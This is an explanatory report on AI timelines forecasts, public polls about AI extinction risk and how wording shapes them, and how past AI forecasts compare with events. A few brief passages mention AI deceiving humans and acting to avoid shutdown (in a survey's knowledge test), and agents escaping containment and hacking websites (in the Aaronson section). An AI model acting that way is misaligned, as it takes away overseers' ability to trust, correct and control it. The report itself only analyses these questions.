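The current uplift and its growth rate affect the date much more than the final requirement does, but both are hard to measure. The 1.04 is the low end of a METR study's result. METR thought that result was too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies a doubling time of only two months, which would bring AC forward to spring 2027.

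The authors adjusted those two months to about three and a half because the surveys coincided with an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for researchers who thought progress was slower. The formula's precise answer therefore depends on a number that was more than doubled by judgement. Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three ways of dating AC gave nearly the same result, but he had chosen the inputs to all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that supported their existing views.

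They also adjust the model's results. In August Brendan Halstead thought its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

### The November revision

Less than three months later, new evidence made these forecasts out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

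Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate. The median date for SAR in these simulations was February 2027. Also requiring a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates, because it ruled out many of the simulations with the fastest growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

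Discarding simulations that don't match the evidence is sound if the model's structure is right. But when a model assigns less than 4% probability to what happened, its structure may be wrong, in which case the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for an explanation but reached no strong conclusion. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors.

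The METR assessment, which influenced them more than any other evidence, is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The extrapolations are not independent confirmation either, since several use Anthropic's own data or METR's estimate.

The November dates also depend on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Someone who expects a pause should give a later date, even if they accept every technical estimate.

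### The case for slower progress

Faster coding shortens only the part of a research project spent on coding. If coding takes 30% of the time, making it 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.4 times faster. If a tenth of the time goes on steps that nobody can speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish, the project can become at most ten times faster, even if everything else is instant. According to a July 2026 report described in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, even millions of automated researchers might not produce a rapid explosion in capabilities, because some research has to happen in sequence.

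Computing power is the most widely discussed bottleneck. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strictest version of this view, which holds that scarce computing power would already have prevented such a speed-up. But computing power could still become the limit after a few more doublings of labour. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case better researchers would still have to wait for more chips. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence.

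Growth in computing may slow down. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. They also expected training computation and research staff to grow more slowly. Progress could speed up overall only if automation more than offset this slowdown.

Data could be another limit. The AI Futures Model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland suspects that this makes its dates slightly too early. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check thousands of attempts quickly. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

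Physical work would delay HLMI much more than SAR, because HLMI includes manual tasks. It could also slow the research loop. An automated researcher could design a new chip in a day, but a factory would need months to make it. The AI Futures Model leaves out automated chip design and manufacture, which could eventually shorten such delays.

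## What the public believes, and how poll wording changes it

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 53% of American adults thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. About seven months later, Jain (2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Both polls had large national samples, and the AI news in those months was not reassuring enough to halve the share of people who were worried, so most of the difference probably comes from how the pollsters asked the question.

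### The main polls

YouGov, polling for Yahoo, asked 1,770 people how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose "very likely", 34% "somewhat likely", 32% "not very likely" and 14% "not likely at all". (The first two total 53% before rounding.) Nobody could answer "not sure", so people with no opinion had to choose likely or unlikely.

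Two polls came out within ten days of the September 2026 warnings by Anthropic researchers. Public First, a London polling company, ran one of them for Politico. In that poll, 17% of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% saw a moderate one, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), an Anadolu news agency report in the Express Tribune. These add up to 63%, which the article rounds to "about two-thirds".

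CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, describes the other poll. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and they preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. Such harm could be much less severe than extinction, such as an AI agent emptying a few bank accounts.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the largest majority, with 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

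| Poll | Date | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
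| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

All four polls questioned only Americans, so they are no guide to opinion in other countries.

### Why these answers are not probabilities

The 53% in the Yahoo poll is the share of people who answered "likely", whereas P(doom) is a probability that one person holds. The same poll result could therefore come from very different beliefs. If everyone who answered "likely" meant a 30% chance and everyone else meant 1%, the average P(doom) would be about 16%. If the first group meant 70% and the others 20%, it would be about 47%.

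The Yahoo results suggest that many people use "somewhat likely" for anything that seems possible. In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people could not control it. So at least 24% called both likely, though the two seem incompatible. In another question, only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least 6% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not expect its effect to be mostly negative.

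Being "concerned" is even less like giving a probability, because concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be. A parent who puts the risk at 1% may be very concerned, while someone who puts it at 50% but feels powerless may have stopped worrying. People can also be concerned about AI without having a specific disaster in mind. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people in the spring which words described their feelings about advances in AI, 47% chose "concerned" and 54% chose "cautious". Quinnipiac's wording is even easier to agree with, because people only have to be concerned that AI *could potentially threaten* survival. It also doesn't specify who would be to blame. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

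"A moderate risk" has the same problem. Most people would call a 1% chance of a plane crash an enormous risk but ignore a 1% chance of rain. Of these results, the 17% who answered "almost certain" in the Politico poll come closest to a number. If they all meant at least 90%, the average P(doom) would be at least 15%, even if everyone else thought the risk was zero. But some may have chosen the strongest answer to express alarm or dislike of AI companies. The answer also has no deadline, so it can't be compared with a forecast for 2100.

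Asking people to rank causes of extinction avoids vague words, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war. Someone who thought extinction almost impossible could still have chosen nuclear war as one of its most likely causes.

People's political priorities also suggest that many "likely" answers are not firm expectations. Jain reported that just 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and that 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out. Only about 2% of voters therefore thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely, barely more than the share among everyone else. Some may think the danger is distant or that politicians can't do anything about it.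 Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives.

### Before and after the September 2026 warnings

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, cites the Yahoo and Politico polls and concludes that the September warnings "did move the numbers". But the polls' different wording could easily account for the increase from 53% to 63%, which is too large to be sampling error (the margins of error are 3.1 and 2.2 points, or about 3.8 points for the difference). Someone with a P(doom) of 10% might reasonably answer "not very likely" to Yahoo and "a moderate risk" to Politico, and so seem more worried without having changed their mind. Starting from Jain's 27% in June would give an apparent rise of 36 points, which would be just as unreliable.

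To measure the effect of the warnings, a pollster would have to ask the same question, with the same answer options, shortly before and after them. Quinnipiac came close, but it asked about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives rather than about extinction. In September, 53% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good, about the same share as in March. The warnings may still have changed opinions about extinction, because someone can expect AI to be useful at work and dangerous in the long run.

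Since 2023, YouGov has asked people several times how concerned they are, "if at all", that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat), though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. The total was 43% of 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% of 1,110 adults by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. A pollster who compares later results only with those from 2024 could therefore mistake a return to earlier levels of concern for a new rise.

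In September 2026 YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Because the comparison covers three years, the whole rise could have happened before the September warnings. A change on only one side of politics can be hard to see in a national average. The Politico poll found a smaller divide, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

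Repeating a question makes its results comparable over time, but any bias in the wording remains. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that features of YouGov's concern question probably bias the answers. One possible problem is that the question asks how concerned people are about the end of the human race without first asking whether they expect it. Early in 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology", rather than AI, ending the human race, and 41% of respondents were concerned. AI is a technology, so consistent people should be at least as concerned about technology in general as about AI alone. YouGov could test whether they are by randomly assigning each version of the question to half of a sample.

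In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Asking people for a number avoids vague words, but the format of the answer can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

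The institute later asked the same group again, this time showing them examples of low-probability events and having them answer in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction by 2100 fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

Small probabilities are awkward to express in a percentage box. People tend to think in whole numbers between 0 and 100, so someone who considers extinction very unlikely but possible may write 1% or 2%. To answer "one in a million", they would have to write 0.0001%, and many people would get the zeros wrong. In the "1 in X" format, they would only have to write a million for X. The examples may also have affected answers by reminding people how rare some events are. The institute changed the examples and the format together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

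The lower median is not necessarily more accurate. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The 1 in 15 million figure would be right only if humanity were over a thousand times safer than a typical mammal species, despite having nuclear weapons. Most respondents probably had no definite number in mind, and the answer format affected which part of the scale they chose.

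Format also affects how people react to a risk that someone else has calculated. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally find "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less alarming than "5 in 100". These effects are much too small to explain a factor of 750,000. The paper recommends giving a risk in more than one format. A pollster could similarly show "1 in 50" to someone who writes 2% and let them revise the answer.

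Explaining the scale may help too. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI will have experiences of its own, told respondents what 0%, 50% and 100% mean before asking for forecasts. That should reduce the number of people who write 50% when they mean "I don't know", but it does not make it easier to express very small probabilities, such as one in a million.

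The percentage results are one of the few direct comparisons between the public and specialists. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the graduates' 2% lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. But the graduates' answers changed so much with the question's format that their closeness to the experts' is weak evidence of agreement. The specialists' own figures may also depend on the format. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute wrote that the organisers had thought hard about framing effects but had spent little time on this one, and that its size surprised them. People who have already worked out a probability are probably less affected by the format, but finding out how much less would require repeating the test with superforecasters and AI experts.

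### When people expect advanced AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults on when two kinds of AI would arrive. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey. Respondents read that "expert-level AI" works independently and matches skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and that "superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. For each, they chose an answer from "already exists" to "more than 20 years", or answered "never" or "not sure".

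Very few respondents thought that expert-level or superhuman AI would never arrive. They disagreed about when, and expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI. Few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though they had just read that many AI researchers believe this could happen within months or weeks. On a separate question about how development would go, 75% thought expert-level AI would be developed and 15% thought something would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%.

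These dates can't be compared directly with the medians from expert surveys. Each person picked one period and gave no probabilities, so someone nearly sure of AI within ten years would give the same answer as someone who thought that period only slightly more likely than the others. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about eight-hour software tasks allows a fairer comparison, and there the public's median date was seven years later than the experts'.

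Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about current AI were more worried. Of those with high scores on a test of what AI can already do, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But the test's correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who see AI as dangerous would tend to get those items right, which may explain part of the link.

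### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares presented the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, to about 180 people at Harvard University. He spoke for 13 minutes and discussed the arguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, then the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin objected, for example, that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event.

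Attendees answered anonymously on their phones. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They chose one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the effect, because a median can jump a whole band when a few people near the middle move. Of the 89 people, 54 kept their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. If each answer counts as the midpoint of its band, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

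| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern could mean that newcomers learned something the others had already heard, or that newcomers are easier to persuade, whichever side is speaking. The fall among the experts comes from only two people. The experts were also self-described, which can be misleading. In Bryson Gillette's poll, people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI were more likely than average to think that something would prevent expert-level AI (25% against 15%), while those who scored well on the knowledge test were less likely to think so (8%).

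The study had no comparison group that heard a sceptical speaker or no speaker, and no later survey to see whether the change lasted. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early, the matched answers overstate its effect. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

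Kestin and Soares compare the audience's starting median with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, but the questions differ in ways that would raise the audience's answers. The Harvard audience had to assume that nobody would interfere with AI companies, while the researchers did not. The researchers could also write any number, while the audience chose from bands that put "roughly a coin flip" in the middle and had only one option for any risk below 5%, whether 4% or one in a million.

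One Harvard question had the same wording as earlier polls. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, and afterwards 96% did. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. Opinion may have changed by 2026, but the gap between the audience and the students is so large that it is probably due more to who chooses to attend a talk about human extinction.

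## How past AI forecasts have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but many of the same forecasters have predicted AI test results, company revenues and the dates of particular achievements. Enough of those predictions can now be checked to compare groups of forecasters. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the main exceptions were a few prominent people who overestimated it.

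### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) about AI, weapons and climate technology had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and specialists assigned in 2022 to four AI results that later occurred. Three are scores on standard tests for language models. For the fourth, AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students.

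| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One such unlikely result would prove little. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters and 1 in 500 according to the specialists, which would favour the specialists by a factor of about 65. But the results were far from independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the specialists by a factor of only about two to four.

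Superforecasters and specialists were still about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, specialists more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists expected faster change in both fields, which made them more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The tournament therefore doesn't support a general rule that whoever expects more from a new technology is right.

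Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat extending the trend either. This gives some support to the trend-based timelines, at least over two or three years.

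### Forecasts for 2025 by people who follow AI

A group of enthusiasts did better at forecasting results on AI tests. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 people, mainly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. This put their views much closer to those of AI safety specialists than to those of AI researchers in general. The table shows some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

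| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
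| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The starting scores had already jumped to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI announced its o3 model, so the forecasts for those two tests were less impressive than they look.

The respondents' revenue forecasts were much less accurate. Part of the error came from the starting value, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even from the correct starting value, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

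Respondents also forecast OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from "medium" to "high", and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help in making a weapon of this kind. Of these scored forecasts, this one comes closest to P(doom), but OpenAI rates what a model could help someone do, so the rating can rise without any attack taking place.

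Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. One reason is that people with long timelines don't necessarily expect low test scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who thinks full automation is decades away largely because he considers the tests a poor measure of progress towards it. So an accurate forecast of FrontierMath scores can't settle whether he is right about automation.

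### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

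Many of the examples come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined in August 2025:

- On FrontierMath, Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most panellists expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, again well above average. AI had reached 53% a year before that date.
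- Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. It did so in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion in July.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey had expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. LEAP's panellists made their forecasts months later, for a date a year further off, yet most gave a lower number. If both questions counted scores in the same way, the information needed for a good forecast was available, and most of the panel gave it too little weight.

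Todd explains two mistakes in his own forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also underestimated how fast low scores could rise. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% after two years. Someone who sees it rise two points in the first six months, and assumes it will gain two points in each later period, will forecast only 10%.

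Todd has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. A finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress supports his position, and he chose which forecasts to compare. But he also reports his own failures, including a forecast of AI company revenue that may prove too high, and agrees that forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now were right.

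The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with the median superforecaster. That standard is demanding for geopolitics but, given the results above, much easier to meet on questions about AI progress.

### Mathematics, 28 years early

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024 the 1,580 researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) also lists the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a 1946 question about points in a plane, among the long-standing problems that mathematicians and AI resolved that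 year.

If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. Other groups also gave low chances. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. At a constant rate, that is about 6% a year. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Even in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave only about 5% for that year.

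Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the breakthrough in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but so many people make bold claims about AI that one of them was likely to be right.

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt would win $250 if he was right and pay $750 if he was wrong, so the bet made sense for him only if he put the chance of such papers below 25%. He conceded in August 2026, before AI had met the terms, because he expected it to do so very soon.

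In an interview for Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt said he had expected AI to do mathematics in a more human way. In 2025 he noticed that models knew far more than any mathematician but produced little good work, and concluded that they lacked some essential abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he thought, and others were unnecessary because models could compensate with their superhuman strengths. He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any other. That is still false, since models do well in only a small part of what mathematicians do.

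Litt's experience makes it harder to treat a milestone as evidence of general ability, because AI reached the milestone early without having all the skills that people expected it to need. An AI might similarly become dangerous while still lacking some ordinary human abilities, so a list of things it can't do is weak evidence that it is safe.

Mathematics also changed so fast that forecasters had little time to correct their forecasts. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that IMO gold was the headline news in the middle of 2025. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 16 months later, so a forecaster who waited for IMO gold before taking such a proof seriously had only 16 months to adjust.

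### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it includes numerical predictions with dates as well as a story. In February 2026, two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, compared its predictions for 2025 with events. They expressed each result as a pace relative to the scenario, so an event predicted for eight months after publication that actually took 12 months would have a pace of 8/12, or 67%.

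Their overall figure was about 65%. They later added that data up to July 2026 suggested about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the range at 70% to 90%. The individual results were uneven. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation was predicted to reach $500 billion in June 2025 but did so in October. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score by then was only 74.5%.

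AI 2027 describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, beginning about 21 months after publication and ending after about 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, running from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. This calculation assumes that the remaining events will happen in the same order, which the early results can't establish.

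Todd points out that AI 2027 described the course its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. A median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. A pace below 100% therefore does not mean that the authors were more optimistic about AI than the evidence justified. Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue figure was too low. The leading company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

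The authors had to make several choices as they graded their own work:

- They averaged by category to get about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, or a median of 84%, but they thought this a worse measure.
- The pace for METR's time horizons was 104% of a typical run of their original model, but only 66% of the curve they had published, which contained an error.
- The speed-up that AI gives to software research was behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start.
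- For the August update they dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. This may have raised the result, since the scenario had been far too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified.

They disclosed all of this, and they preferred the lower average even though it went against their own interests. But an independent grader could reasonably have reached a figure well above or below 65%, and none has published a full assessment.

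The scenario was less accurate on politics than on technology. In it, China's government was consolidating the country's AI projects and prioritizing computing power by mid-2026, but the authors found no sign of this. They also thought AI companies had weaker security than the scenario described. Their biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI, although they suspect their survey question measured it poorly.

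Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who also worked on AI 2027, calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" account of the next four years. People remember the 2021 scenario partly because it succeeded, while failed scenarios by unknown authors from the same year have been forgotten.

### Predictions that came too early

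Some famous forecasts erred in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, marking four of those wrong. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.

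In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals still have too few. AI Forecast Ledger judged the forecast by employment, although Hinton's claim was about performance. The growth in jobs shows that his advice was bad, but it doesn't show how good the software was in 2021, because an AI can read scans better than a doctor without replacing the doctor. Hinton was too quick to infer what would happen from what a machine would be able to do, and a P(doom) requires a much longer inference of the same kind.

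A score of one in five can be consistent with Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, because the website marks a prediction as wrong whether it comes true three months late or never, while Todd looks at how late it was. The website also picks the most publicized claims, which tend to be the most extreme, and 11 predictions are too few to show that any group is unreliable.

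The one successful forecast was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It is credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky because of a bet with Paul Christiano, but Yudkowsky had not expected it to happen. He had given it a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano had given it 8%. The result therefore favours Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's by about two to one. It provides little evidence about which of them is right about the probability of doom, which Yudkowsky puts above 95% and Christiano at 46%.

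### Does short-range accuracy carry over to risk?

Participants in the XPT forecast both near-term events and risks up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute divided them into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

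Forecasting skill and risk estimates may be unrelated, but the test was too weak to establish that. Suppose the true correlation between them is 0.3, and luck causes 80% of the variation in scores over 38 questions. The observed correlation would then average 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. With 169 participants, chance often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so researchers would probably miss a true correlation of 0.3.

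Judging forecasters only on the AI questions favours the specialists, who also gave the higher risks. But this can't justify a very high P(doom). The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by AI at 0.38% and the specialists put it at 3%, so a reader who weights them equally gets an average of 1.7%. If the AI results lead the reader to give the specialists three times as much weight, the average rises to 2.3%. Even complete trust in the specialists would raise it only to 3%. Giving the specialists more weight also assumes that people who were better at predicting test scores are better at predicting whether AI will kill everyone.

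### Should faster progress raise a P(doom)?

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that 20 years ago many academics thought an AI takeover without warning was implausible. They expected to see signs first, such as AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites, or AI solving Millennium problems, and said that would be the time to panic. Both signs have now appeared. Aaronson argues that sceptics should keep to what they said, and objects to those who instead choose a new sign and promise to worry when that one arrives.

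A sign named in advance is good evidence because nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit a preferred conclusion. How much its appearance should change a forecaster's estimate depends on how likely it was to appear if AI turns out to be safe. Suppose a sceptic starts with a P(doom) of 5% and thinks the sign was certain to appear before a catastrophe. If it had only a 30% chance of appearing otherwise, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 15%. If it had a 90% chance, the estimate rises only to about 5.5%.

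One of Aaronson's two signs, an AI solving a Millennium problem, is mainly evidence about timelines, because any sufficiently capable AI could do this whether or not people could control it. The other, an agent breaking out of a test, is also some evidence about control, though it may reflect careless security more than dangerous goals.

The more a forecaster doubted that AGI would arrive, the more its earlier arrival should raise their P(doom). The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 more than four times as high when they assumed AGI by 2070, so someone who shared their doubts about AGI but no longer has them should raise their estimate by about the same factor. But the sceptics in the institute's 2023 collaboration already thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, so becoming certain of it would barely change their estimate.

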